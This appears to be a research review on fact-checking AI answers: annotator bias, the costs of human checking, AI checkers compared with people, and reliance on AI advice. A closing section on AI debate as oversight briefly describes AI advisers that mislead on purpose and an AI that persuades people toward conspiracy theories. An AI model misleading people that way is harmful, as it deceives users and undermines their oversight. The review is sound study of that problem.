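Adding more annotators doesn't remove a bias they all share, so changing the task is more promising. In AggreFact-CNN, most of the labels came either from annotators who marked individual errors or from a rule that a summary counted as faithful only if every annotator gave it the top score for consistency. Only 2% of its "faithful" summaries were suspicious. This is weak evidence that stricter procedures produce better labels, because the test sets also differ in other ways. When the bias comes from seeing the same evidence, as with the annotators who read the same pages in the same order, the remedy is to have people search separately.

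When a question is unclear, having more checkers can help reveal the problem. If five people split three to two over whether a budget is large, the researcher learns that the claim needs rewriting. A majority vote would hide this by treating the more popular reading as correct. Low confidence from AI models may be a similar but weaker warning. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question wordings, the models' average confidence in their answers rose by 2 to 11 points.

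The audits do not show how common each cause is. In the science and mathematics questions, most of the faulty answers were incorrect, and few were vague or incomplete. But the corrected key alone does not show whether an incorrect answer was a slip or a belief that many specialists share.

These results undermine the human-standard view where it relies on a single overall verdict or on an answer key that nobody has rechecked. They support the AI-first view on one point, that a label may well be wrong when a capable model disagrees with it. They fit the combination view best, because AI models helped to find suspicious items and people decided which were errors. Both steps were necessary. Even when all five of Zhang and colleagues' models rejected a sentence, the reviewer did not confirm the error in 11% to 50% of cases, depending on the test set. But a review that starts from labels that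 models disagree with cannot find mistakes the models share with the human labelers, so some errors will remain even after a careful audit.

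## How long human checking takes and what it costs

A lay checker can judge a sentence in a couple of minutes, while a fact-checking organisation may need two weeks for one claim. The organisation takes longer partly because it checks more carefully, and partly because it may have to produce an article that its editors are willing to defend in public rather than a label in a spreadsheet.

### Professional fact-checks

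Kate Wilkinson of Full Fact told Poynter (2022) that a fact-check can take 15 minutes or two weeks, depending on how easy the data is to find. For *The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), Full Fact interviewed fact-checkers around the world. Organisations in Turkey, Spain and Colombia said that requesting data under transparency laws had delayed important fact-checks by months. Most interviewees also thought it important to try to contact the person who made the claim, even though this can delay publication. Africa Check's team in Senegal described identifying a claim's source as half the work. Editing also takes time, since one organisation had up to six layers of it and another required at least four editors to approve a draft.

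Journalists can work on other claims while they wait for a fact-check to be reviewed. A member of Full Fact's news team writes in *From deepfakes to conspiracy theories* (2025) that one fact-checker may have as many as five pieces in progress, each going back and forth with a reviewer and then a subeditor. A fact-check that takes two weeks to appear may therefore have taken much less than two weeks' work.

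Most measured times are delays between when a claim appears and when it is checked. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) followed 63 narratives on X that fact-checkers eventually covered. The median first fact-check came four days after the narrative appeared, when 79% of the posts about it were already up. For 32% of the narratives, it took more than a week. Volunteers are faster, but still slower than a chatbot. *Better with Experience* (2026) found that the first Community Note on a health post on X took a median of six to seven hours to appear, and the crowd took about as long again to reach a verdict on whether the note was helpful.

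Professionals work faster when they only have to give a verdict. In *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) hired seven professionals to check 174 claims less than a day old in a six-day study. That is an average of at least four verdicts per person per day, or under two hours each in an eight-hour day. The real pace was higher because some claims received more than one verdict.

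Fact-checks also sell for much more than verdicts alone. Full Fact reported in 2019 that Facebook had paid it about $171,800 for 96 fact-checks, or roughly $1,800 each. In 2018 Facebook paid the French newspaper Libération $245,000 for 290, or about $845 each. These payments may be more or less than the work cost. Aslett and colleagues, who needed only a verdict, paid their professionals $10 per article. A developer checking AI answers usually buys something closer to the $10 verdict, since there is no claimant to trace or contact, though the checker still has to find the evidence.

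### What extra minutes buy

*Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020) describes what professionals do with the extra time. Given a claim about purchases, a professional would check the year, find out how shops and online retailers count sales, and break the figures down by country. Volunteers and paid online workers more often relied on a general understanding of the subject. They were also poor at judging which claims needed more work. They were only 4% more accurate on claims they considered easy than on those they called medium or hard, and their accuracy was the same for medium and hard claims. Telling lay checkers to spend longer on difficult claims may therefore achieve little.

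In the first wave of experiments in the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues, lay raters checked an average of 25.2 AI-written sentences an hour, or about 2.4 minutes each, and were right 75.1% of the time. In a later wave, the average was 13.0 an hour, or about 4.6 minutes each, and raters without AI help were right 82.7% of the time. Their accuracy was nearly eight percentage points higher than in the first wave, but the extra two minutes per sentence may not explain the difference.

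However, the raters had also practised between the two waves, on this task and on fact-checking tasks for other teams. The speeds are also not quite comparable, because nobody in the first wave had AI help, while the later figure averages four experiments, three of which gave raters an AI assistant's material to read as well. Such material had slowed raters down in earlier tests, so those without it probably took less than 4.6 minutes.

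Other results from the same project suggest that extra time alone does little to improve accuracy. Raters who could double their hourly pay by being at least 80% accurate worked more slowly, but their accuracy on 280 difficult sentences was 68.9%, against 67.3% without the bonus, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The bonus seemed to help on the sentences the AI had judged wrongly, where accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. Raters who saw only a list of search results took the longest and were no more accurate than raters without help.

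The evidence that practice improved accuracy is somewhat stronger. Between the middle and last waves, the accuracy of unassisted raters on those 280 sentences rose from 67.3% to 74.1%, while the average speed changed little, from 14.2 to 13.0 ratings an hour. This is only suggestive, because both speeds mix raters with and without AI help, the last wave included easier sentences, and weaker raters may have dropped out.

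In the first wave, the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time and took about 5.5 ratings, or 13 minutes of work, per sentence. A single rater in the last wave was right slightly more often and probably took less than five minutes. If practice explains this improvement, using experienced raters saves considerable time.

### A budget for a thousand answers

Niwa and colleagues report the cost of their labels in unusual detail. Their three annotators spent 294 hours, about three minutes per judgement. Each judgement cost $2.50, so a claim with three judgements cost $7.50. The labelling company therefore charged about $50 per hour of annotation, which is not necessarily what the annotators earned.

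The price covers reading the question, the answer and the web pages, and recording the verdict. It does not cover the automated search for those pages or the researchers' preparation of the data. Annotators who had to find their own evidence would need longer than three minutes. Because many claims were undecidable or impossible to evaluate, each claim marked true or false cost about $12.40.

At 11.3 claims per answer, checking one answer costs about $85 and takes 102 minutes of work. Checking a thousand answers costs about $85,000 and takes 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The table compares this with some cheaper options.

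| Who checks | Price per claim | Price for 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three annotators, every claim | $7.50 | $85,000 |
| One annotator, every claim | $2.50 | $28,000 |
| Three annotators, only claims that directly answer the question | $7.50 | $21,000 |
| GPT-4o with web search | $0.03 | $340 |
| ClaimCheck | $0.01 | $110 |

Using one annotator saves two thirds of the money but hides any disagreement between annotators. Checking only direct answers saves even more, but in the Japanese data it would have missed the 180 of 250 false claims that were in the supplementary detail.

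The AI prices come from *ClaimCheck* (2025), which describes a fact-checking system built on small language models and compares it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The three-cent price includes the web search and is 1/250 of what Niwa and colleagues paid per claim.

Even so, checking with AI can cost much more than writing with it. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check misleading articles that language models had written. Checking the articles cost between 3 and 169 times as much as producing them. The agent still could not settle some of the invented claims, because that would have required an expert or data that is not public.

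A human reviewer would be the main expense. At $50 an hour, one minute of opening a source and confirming what it says costs 83 cents, about 28 times as much as a three-cent AI check. Caulfield's agent could work overnight without him, but most of the cost advantage disappears if a person has to validate every result.

### Why people can check only a sample

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a day. At 102 minutes each, checking them all as Niwa and colleagues did would take more than 200,000 people working eight-hour days. Fact-checking organisations could not supply that many people. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counts only 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide. The checks would also come too late, since users read an answer as soon as it appears.

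Developers can still have people check a random sample. If a share *p* of claims is false, and the developer wants to estimate *p* to within a margin *E* with 95% confidence, the number of claims to check is approximately:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *E*²

Estimating an error rate near 5% to within two percentage points requires checking about 460 claims (3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.0004). At $7.50 each, this would cost about $3,450, whether the chatbot gives a thousand answers a day or a million. Halving the margin to one point would require four times as many claims.

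The formula assumes that the claims are independent, but a model that misunderstands a question may make several related mistakes in one answer. About 41 answers would supply 460 claims, but if the correlation between errors in the same answer is 0.1, the required number of claims roughly doubles, to about 930. Taking one claim from each of 460 answers avoids this, though the annotators then have to read 460 answers for context. The margin also covers only random sampling error, so a larger sample won't help if the checkers tend to miss a certain kind of error.

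A sample big enough to measure the overall error rate can easily contain none of the worst errors. Suppose one claim in a thousand is dangerously wrong, such as a tenfold error in a drug dose. The chance that 460 random claims include no such error is 0.999⁴⁶⁰, or 63%. The table shows how this chance rises as errors become rarer.

| Frequency of the error | Chance that 460 claims contain none | Claims needed for a 95% chance of including one | Cost at $7.50 per claim |
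|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 300 | $2,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | $22,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 30,000 | $225,000 |

These figures assume that the checkers recognise the error. If they miss half of such errors, the sample has to be twice as large. Even if they find no dangerous errors in 460 claims, the true rate could be as high as 0.65%, at the 95% confidence level. For a chatbot that makes a million claims a day, that would be 6,500 dangerous errors.

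Cost therefore strongly favours the AI-first view when every answer has to be checked. Developers can still afford to use human verdicts as the standard for testing a model or an AI checker, because a random sample of a few hundred well-checked claims may be enough to measure an overall error rate. To find rare, serious errors, people have to look where such errors are most likely, for example in answers about medicine or among claims that an AI checker has flagged. These claims are not typical, so the share that turn out to be false can't be used as the model's error rate, and the developer still needs the random sample.

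## Whether AI checkers are more accurate than people

AI checkers cost far less than people, and in most comparisons since 2024 they have been at least as accurate as lay checkers. Comparing them with professionals is harder, partly because most tests use the professionals' verdicts as the correct answers.

### SAFE and its critics

The best-known claim that AI can check facts better than people comes from Google DeepMind. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Factuality in Large Language Models*, introduced the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, or SAFE, which checks a long answer in four steps:

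1. A language model splits the answer into individual facts.
2. It rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone. In a biography of the computer scientist Quoc V. Le, "he joined Google Brain" would become "Quoc V. Le joined Google Brain".
3. It decides whether the fact is relevant to the question.
4. It runs several Google searches and labels the fact supported or not supported by the results.

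The researchers ran SAFE on 16,011 facts from FActScore, an existing set of AI-written biographies that paid workers had already labelled. SAFE gave the same label as the workers 72.0% of the time. The researchers then investigated 100 of the disputed facts, chosen at random. SAFE was right on 76 of them, according to VentureBeat. Wei and colleagues say it was right four times as often as the workers, so the workers must have been right on about 19. Neither was right on the other five or so, which is possible because a fact could also be irrelevant. If the 100 cases are typical, the full set divides roughly as follows.

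| Outcome | Share of all facts | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE and the workers gave the same label | 72% | 11,530 |
| They differed and SAFE was right | 21% | 3,410 |
| They differed and the workers were right | 5% | 850 |
| They differed and neither was right | 1% | 220 |

SAFE's net advantage over all the facts was therefore about 16 percentage points. This estimate rests on only 100 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 20. Nobody rechecked the facts that SAFE and the workers labeled the same way, but mistakes there would lower both scores equally and not change the gap. If all those shared labels were correct, SAFE labeled about 93% of the facts correctly and the workers about 77%, so these are the highest possible scores. SAFE also cost about a twentieth as much as the workers.

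The researchers called this superhuman performance. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of overhyped claims, replied that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, and compared the claim to calling the chess software of 1985 superhuman. Later work at the same company supports his point. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, against 75.1% for individual raters, but expert fact-checkers did better than both.

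The adjudication may also have favoured SAFE, because the people who decided the 100 cases had built it. The workers had judged the facts against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. A worker following the instructions would mark a true fact "not supported" if Wikipedia did not mention it, and would lose to SAFE if another site confirmed it. So some of the 76 wins probably came from better sources rather than better judgement. A developer could remove that advantage by giving the workers a search engine too.

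Biographies are also fairly easy to check, because they are full of dates, degrees and job titles that someone has written down. Wei and colleagues then used SAFE to score 13 models on questions from 38 topics, including the Antarctic Treaty and the ghost orchid. The comparison with the workers does not show how accurate SAFE would be relative to people on those topics.

Other researchers soon found faults in SAFE. For *VERISCORE* (2024), three experienced annotators compared the claims SAFE extracted from 120 texts with those from a newer method. They preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 comparisons, and were hesitant in 19 of those. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) attributes some wrong verdicts to SAFE reading only the snippets on Google's results page. SAFE rejected one correct fact because the snippets did not mention it. In another case it sent five queries,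 got similar misleading snippets each time, and accepted the false claim that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations. Another checker, BAFE, sent one query, processed the top five results carefully and got the right answer.

BAFE also agreed with human labels more often than SAFE did. This is weaker evidence than the two examples, because Wei and colleagues found that when SAFE disagreed with a human label, the label was usually wrong. A checker could therefore agree with the labels more often by making the same mistakes as people.

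### A small model and two graduate students

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, tested a newer model, gpt-5-nano (a small OpenAI model from 2025), on the FActScore biographies. Before using it to label claims, they compared its labels with those of two graduate students, who independently labelled 200 randomly chosen claims and agreed on 73.0% of them. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77.0%.

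When three checkers give yes/no labels and disagree, two always outvote the third. The percentages imply that all three agreed on about 126 claims. The model was outvoted on about 20, and each student on about 27. A difference of seven claims could easily be chance, so the result supports only Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the model was on a par with an individual annotator.

With three checkers it is also possible to estimate how accurate each one is without an answer key, provided their errors are independent and they do equally well on true and false claims. Let *d* = 2*a* − 1, where *a* is a checker's accuracy, so that *d* is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Two checkers then agree on this share of claims:

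agreement = (1 + *d*₁ × *d*₂) / 2

The product of the two students' *d* values is therefore 2 × 0.73 − 1, or 0.46. The products for the model and each student are 0.53 and 0.54. Multiplying the last two and dividing by the first leaves the square of the model's own *d*:

0.53 × 0.54 / 0.46 ≈ 0.62

The model's *d* is then about 0.79, which means an accuracy of 89%. The same calculation gives about 84% for each student. So agreement figures can be evidence that an AI is more accurate than the people it is compared with, even when nobody knows the right answers. But the estimate depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A bias that the students shared but the model did not, such as passing claims that were mostly right, would make the model look less accurate than it was, while a bias that the model shared with the students would make it look more accurate.

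This was also largely a test of reading, because the model was given the person's Wikipedia page and did not have to search for anything. A cheap model seems to do that part of fact-checking about as well as a graduate student. Finding the right page is harder and needs a different test.

### Professionals and claims less than a day old

Arya and colleagues ran a comparison closer to real fact-checking, in which seven professionals checked 174 claims less than a day old. Their system, RealTiCheck, searches the web for news about a claim and uses a language model to classify each item of evidence as supporting the claim or not. It then labels the claim supported if a large enough share of the evidence supports it. Users can set that share according to which mistakes worry them more.

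At a threshold of 75%, the professionals agreed with 88% of RealTiCheck's "supported" verdicts and would not have passed the other 12%. A threshold of 25% gave a better balance between passing too much and too little, with an F1 score of 0.83 out of 1. This score combines the share of the system's "supported" verdicts that the professionals agreed with and the share of claims the professionals judged "supported" that the system also judged "supported".

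F1 scores tend to be high when most claims are supported. If the professionals had judged 70 out of 100 claims to be supported, a program that called every claim supported without reading it would score 0.82. F1 also doesn't directly measure how many false claims the system caught, which is what someone checking a chatbot most wants to know.

The score rose to 0.87 on claims where the professionals were unanimous. Part of what looks like error by RealTiCheck therefore reflects disagreement among the professionals, although unanimous claims are probably easier for everyone. Most of the shortfall remained even on those claims. Telling whether RealTiCheck is worse than a professional would require scoring each of the seven professionals against the other six in the same way. The test of Grok that Wack and Warren cite included a similar comparison, and Grok agreed with the professionals nearly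 as much as they agreed with one another.

RealTiCheck's score depended heavily on the documents it used. On existing test sets, discarding irrelevant documents raised the score by 14.7%, and also keeping only mainstream news raised the gain to 19.1%. Lay checkers who searched the web also depended heavily on what they read. Following the majority of the evidence often gave worse results than using a well-chosen threshold.

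### Right verdicts for poor reasons

An AI checker can match people's verdicts without checking anything. For *GenAI vs. Human Fact-Checkers*, Tai, Patni and colleagues (2025) collected 415 articles and videos from unreliable websites that American state legislators had shared on Facebook in 2020 and 2021. Human coders, who were not professional fact-checkers, judged about 65% of them misleading. Five language models then rated the same material for credibility without web search.

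The best model, GPT-4o, reached an F1 score of 0.82, averaged over credible and misleading items. Its agreement score with the coders was 0.64, lower than the kappa of 0.8 between the coders themselves. However, the coders' figure comes from a trial on only 30 posts, so the real gap could be much smaller.

Tai and colleagues also read GPT-4o's explanations for its ratings. The explanations mentioned the amount of detail in 315 cases, the quality of references in 176, biased or emotional language in 170 and the website's reputation in 99. GPT-4o tended to treat quotations from public figures as a sign of reliability, although politicians often spread false claims. It identified misleading framing in only 24 cases, and was right in all of them.

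Some of these reasons are better than they sound. The category for detail, for example, included whether a claim fitted known events or had already been debunked. A model's explanation of its rating may also leave out what actually produced the rating. Lay raters who judge a headline in half a minute must rely on similar cues.

Still, the result matters for checking AI answers, because a checker that relied on style could do well on Facebook posts and badly on chatbot answers. Tone and detail help to separate a partisan website from a newspaper, but a chatbot's false statements are usually as calm, detailed and grammatical as its true ones.

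GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer systems that search the web give different kinds of reasons. One of the checks that Caulfield published in November 2026 was of a picture of John F. Kennedy having a back brace fastened. The finished check reported that the picture was at least partly AI-made, that Kennedy did wear a brace, and that a medical review describes the brace's role in his death as disputed. Caulfield added the watermark test himself, but the other points rest on sources that readers can open. But without an error count for all 82 checks, such examples cannot show that the agent is more accurate than a person.

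### Where AI checkers fail

The remaining errors are unevenly spread. In Full Fact's benchmark, the chatbots answered many of the 22 questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes gave an old figure or policy as current and were inconsistent about naming their sources. In a handful of cases, a model's answer to the same question changed materially over the ten weeks, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

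An AI checker built on such a model could have the same problem. If it calls a claim true on Sunday and false on Monday, and the facts haven't changed, one of the verdicts must be wrong. A checker whose verdict flips on 10% of claims has an average error rate of at least 5% across the two days. This test is useful because it needs no answer key, but it gives only a minimum error rate because it misses mistakes that the checker repeats every day. It is hard to say whether people are more consistent, because Full Fact did not ask its own staff the same questions every day.

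In its separate trial on new claims, Full Fact found that several models gave misinformation even after it had published an article with the right answer.

The accuracy of AI checkers varies greatly with language. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, tested five older models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages, using published fact-checks as the answer key. The models did worse in languages with less training data. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy on the claims it classified, about 73%, but it declined to classify 43%, so it gave correct verdicts on only about 42% of all the claims. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right on 63% of the claims it classified and declined only 10%, so it gave correct verdicts on about 56% of all the claims.

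The models also made more mistakes on claims worded as facts than on claims worded as opinions, which is surprising because facts should be easier to check. The models may have judged claims false because of opinionated language, which would usually be correct in a collection of published fact-checks, where most claims are false. That would fit what Tai and colleagues found about style. The weaker performance on claims worded as facts is more relevant to AI answers, which consist mostly of plain factual statements.

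Chatbots can do worse in some languages even when they search the web. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit of six commercial chatbots on news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. The chatbots did worse on Hindi news. Nine of the ten sites they cited most were mainly in English, and English Wikipedia was the most cited overall. An English-language source may report a different figure from a local source, and a local journalist would be more likely than a chatbot to notice the difference.

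### When human verdicts define the truth

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center describes a test in which 15 models had to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims. PolitiFact would score 100% by definition, so a model could at best match its score, as on any test that uses human verdicts as the answer key.

As AI checkers improve, a larger share of their apparent errors are really errors in the answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of claims, and the AI's errors are independent of the key's. If the AI is wrong on 20% of claims, around one in six of its apparent errors is really an error in the key. If it is wrong on only 2%, the share is over 70%. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) found early signs of this in a GPT-4o checker, whose apparent errors often coincided with noisy labels or ambiguous fact-checks.

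There are three main ways out, and each has a different weakness.

In blind adjudication, someone who does not know which verdict came from the AI examines each disagreement between the AI and the human fact-checkers, using the evidence from both sides. Wei and colleagues' comparison needed this, with adjudicators who had no stake in SAFE. The method works on real claims from AI answers, and judging evidence is easier than finding it. Keeping the adjudicator blind is difficult because AI-written explanations are often recognisable, but passing on only the verdicts and links to the sources would help.

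This comparison also requires many claims. If the AI is right in 60% of disagreements, a study needs about 200 disagreements to have an 80% chance of showing that this is more than luck. If the AI and the professional disagree on one claim in ten, the professional must check 2,000 claims to find that many. A person also still makes the final decision, so the comparison won't reveal evidence that neither side found or an error that would fool anyone.

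Some claims are settled later by an official count or a court document. If people and AI checkers record their verdicts on the same day, before the answer is known, researchers can later score both against a standard that neither produced. RealTiCheck's 174 claims would be good candidates for rechecking, since evidence on fresh news tends to accumulate. Researchers would have to save the AI's verdicts at the time, because an AI checking the claims later might look up the outcome.

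It is hard to decide what counts as a good verdict. Snopes may have been right, given the evidence it had, to rate the claim about DMX's vaccine "Unproven". Scoring verdicts by the eventual outcome can reward a lucky guess over justified caution. This method also doesn't work for most claims in AI answers, because they concern settled matters that no later event will confirm or refute.

Researchers can test checkers with planted errors. They take statements they have good reason to believe are true, change a detail in some of them, and count how many changes each checker catches. They know which statements are false because they changed them. Chen and colleagues had a language model alter claims to look like plausible AI mistakes. They then asked the model whether it might have written the altered claim itself, and had it try again until it answered yes.

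The researchers used these claims to test programs that filter errors out of AI answers. The filters had been tuned on ordinary data to keep the share of error-free answers above a chosen level. With planted errors added, that share fell well below the target, and on mathematics it dropped quickly even when 10% of the claims were planted. An ordinary test had not revealed this weakness.

Planting errors in a text is the easiest way to compare people and AI fairly, since both can check the same statements against an answer key that neither wrote. But the result depends on which errors are planted. If a model picks errors that fooled it, they may be unusually hard for related models to catch and easy for a person, while a wrong digit in a long document may be easier for a model. Planted errors also have to be clearly false, so this method cannot test borderline claims, where professionals disagree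 most.

No comparison so far has tested a current AI agent and an edited fact-checking organisation on the same claims, using an independent answer key. The AI-first view is therefore well supported when AI is compared with lay checkers, but unproven when it is compared with professionals. The pattern of AI errors gives some support to the combination view, because a suitably chosen person could make up for an AI's weakness in Hindi news or recently changed rules.

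## When AI advice helps human checkers and when it misleads them

Even if an AI checker is right more often than a lay checker, it can advise the person instead of replacing them. Many plans keep a person in charge in this way, including Caulfield's human validation and DeepMind's rater assistance. Whether the advice improves the person's verdicts depends on how often they accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

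### Following too much and too little

| The AI's verdict | What the person does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | Right verdict |
| Right | Rejects it | Wrong verdict: under-reliance |
| Wrong | Follows it | Wrong verdict: over-reliance |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Right verdict |

For yes/no claims, let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *f* the share of its right verdicts that the person follows, and *r* the share of its wrong verdicts that the person rejects. The person's accuracy with advice is then:

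accuracy = *p* × *f* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

A person reviewing an AI's verdicts improves on the AI only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. This becomes harder as the AI gets better. Suppose an AI checker gets 90 of 100 claims right, and a reviewer overturns 13% of its right verdicts. The reviewer then introduces about 12 mistakes, so the final result is worse than the AI's own even if the reviewer corrects all ten of the AI's mistakes.

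### Explanations compared with evidence

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment with ChatGPT that measured both kinds of error. In it, 80 online workers each judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other players. The researchers split the workers into five groups of 16 and varied what they saw alongside each claim. This material included ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search program and explanations that ChatGPT wrote from the same paragraphs. ChatGPT's ordinary explanation included a verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims.

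| What people saw besides the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two explanations, one for each side | 73% | 56% |

Across all the claims, people with the explanation were right 74% of the time and people with the passages 73%. People with the explanation took about one minute per claim, compared with two and a half for people with the passages. But they followed 65% of the wrong explanations, and did worse on those claims than people who had no help.

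The reviewers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they rarely became suspicious. Those who caught a mistake had most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim about the death and burial of the American judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave facts that confirmed the claim. The model was GPT-3.5. Current models probably contradict themselves much less often, so reviewers may no longer have their best clue that an explanation is wrong.

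People also rejected 13% of the correct explanations, usually because of something they thought they knew. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they seemed to remember it from a tour.

A reviewer with these habits is more accurate than the AI only if the AI is right less than 73% of the time. ChatGPT was right more often than that, and the people it advised were less accurate than it was. If reviewers treated an AI with 95% accuracy the same way, they would be right only 84% of the time. They would probably learn to trust a better AI more, but then they might also catch fewer of its mistakes.

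Showing people the passages as well as the explanation did little to stop them from following wrong explanations. They still followed 57% of them, although they took 2.7 minutes per claim and so evidently read some of the evidence. They may have done better with the passages alone, but the groups were too small to be sure.

### Mistaken and uncertain verdicts on news

Another early experiment compared ChatGPT's fact-checks with human ones. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers measured discernment, the proportion of true headlines people believed minus the proportion of false headlines they believed.

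Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's did not raise it. This does not clearly show that people are better fact-checkers, because the two sets of fact-checks contained very different information. ChatGPT, again GPT-3.5, correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it confirmed only three, called four false and gave no clear verdict on 13, often saying that it had no information about the event. The human fact-checks worked mainly by making people believe true headlines, which ChatGPT rarely confirmed.

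The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would trust an equally good AI checker. Participants in the ChatGPT groups also knew that ChatGPT had written their fact-checks, while the researchers did not tell the other group that people had written theirs.

When ChatGPT called true headlines false, belief in them fell by nearly 13 points compared with people who saw no fact-checks. Belief in false headlines rose by 9 points when it gave no clear verdict, although there were only two such headlines. Some readers may have taken "unsure" as a sign that the story could well be true. If so, an AI checker that replies "not enough information" still influences what the person decides.

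### Why teams often do worse than the AI alone

These results fit a pattern that extends well beyond fact-checking. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, how well an AI performed alone and how well the two performed together. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

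On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the review shows this contrast well because the researchers used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

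| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who knows birds can see when the AI has misidentified one, but someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling the AI. A lay checker reading a fluent chatbot answer on an unfamiliar subject is probably more like the person judging reviews.

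Most of these experiments used older AI systems that classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI alone. This is a serious gap, because without that measurement an experiment can show that AI helps people but not that people help the AI.

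The two reviews disagree about explanations. In the earlier one, explanations made no significant difference, while in the newer one, people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. The newer review also found that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could explain the results. The researchers also checked only small samples of the agents' work.

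### Two opposed arguments

If people tend to believe a single adviser, a second AI that argues the opposite might make them more careful. AI safety researchers call this setup "debate" and usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

The first encouraging results came from reading tests. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave debaters a science fiction story and asked judges who could not read it to choose between two answers to a question about it. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, many of them from a university debating team, and 74% after talking to one human adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs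 Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with one adviser and 60% with neither.

The judges saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The gain therefore looks larger than a fact-checker could expect, because the 60% comes from people who had almost no information. Someone checking a real claim can search for evidence without a debater's help.

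The reading tests were also too easy because a program marked every quotation that really appeared in the story, and Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only those. They acknowledge that without this, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was correct. No similar program can confirm everything an AI says about the world. A link can show that a quotation is real, but the judge still has to decide whether the source is reliable and whether a better one exists.

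Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran the test on real disputes about Covid-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges, and used claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the single adviser. The judges gave one verdict before hearing any arguments and another at the end. The single adviser's results differed greatly depending on whether it was arguing for the truth.

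| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for the right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

These percentages are close to those of Si and colleagues, whose participants were right 87% of the time with a right explanation and 35% with a wrong one. Debate beat the single adviser because judges often followed wrong advice, and the adviser was designed to be wrong about half the time. If judges kept following advice at the same rate, they would do better with an adviser that was right on more than about 70% of claims than with debate. With an adviser as accurate as DeepMind's AI checker (87.7%), judges would be right about 78% of the time, still well below the adviser's own accuracy.

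Debate is therefore most useful as protection against an adviser that may be misleading people on purpose, which is the case safety researchers worry about. People are not good at recognising such an adviser. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The AI was told to argue either for or against the theory, and it changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. Participants found it more informative when it promoted the theory. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the very large changes, and a later correction could undo the harm from promoting it.

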